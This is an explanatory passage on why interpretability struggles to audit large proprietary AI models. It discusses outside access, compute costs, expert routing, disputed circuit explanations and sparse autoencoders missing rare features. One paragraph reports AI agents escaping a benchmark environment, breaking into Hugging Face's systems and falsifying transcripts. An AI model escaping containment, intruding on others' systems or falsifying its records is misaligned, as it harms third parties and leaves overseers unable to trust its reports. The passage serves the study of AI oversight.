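People outside the company that develops a proprietary model usually can't read or change its activations. They can run the behavioural tests and study models whose weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained description tools for several of these open models. But findings about an open model establish only what is possible in a proprietary one.

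Investigators may see only text, even when a developer invites them in. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability, and that the investigators couldn't query the main model. The investigators also found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. But access to the model's internals might not have been enough. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments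 and long chains of reasoning.

Nobody can yet fully reverse-engineer a leading model. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can already take thousands of GPU hours, and they consider the method intractable for the largest models. Many current models are also harder to analyze because they send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Changing an activation may change which experts are used in later layers, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the output.

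Small networks can be hard to explain too. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes clock arithmetic. Others argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed an alternative. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that one can judge how a model handles a particular task without reconstructing the whole model. They also see some reason for optimism about larger models, citing a 2026 study which suggests that extra capacity lets these models form circuitry for rare tasks, which smaller models neglect in favour of frequent ones. A larger model may therefore be more likely to have sound circuitry for Wilson's disease. But researchers might not find that circuitry, because Korznikov and colleagues' tests with artificial data suggest that sparse autoencoders mostly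 miss rare features.
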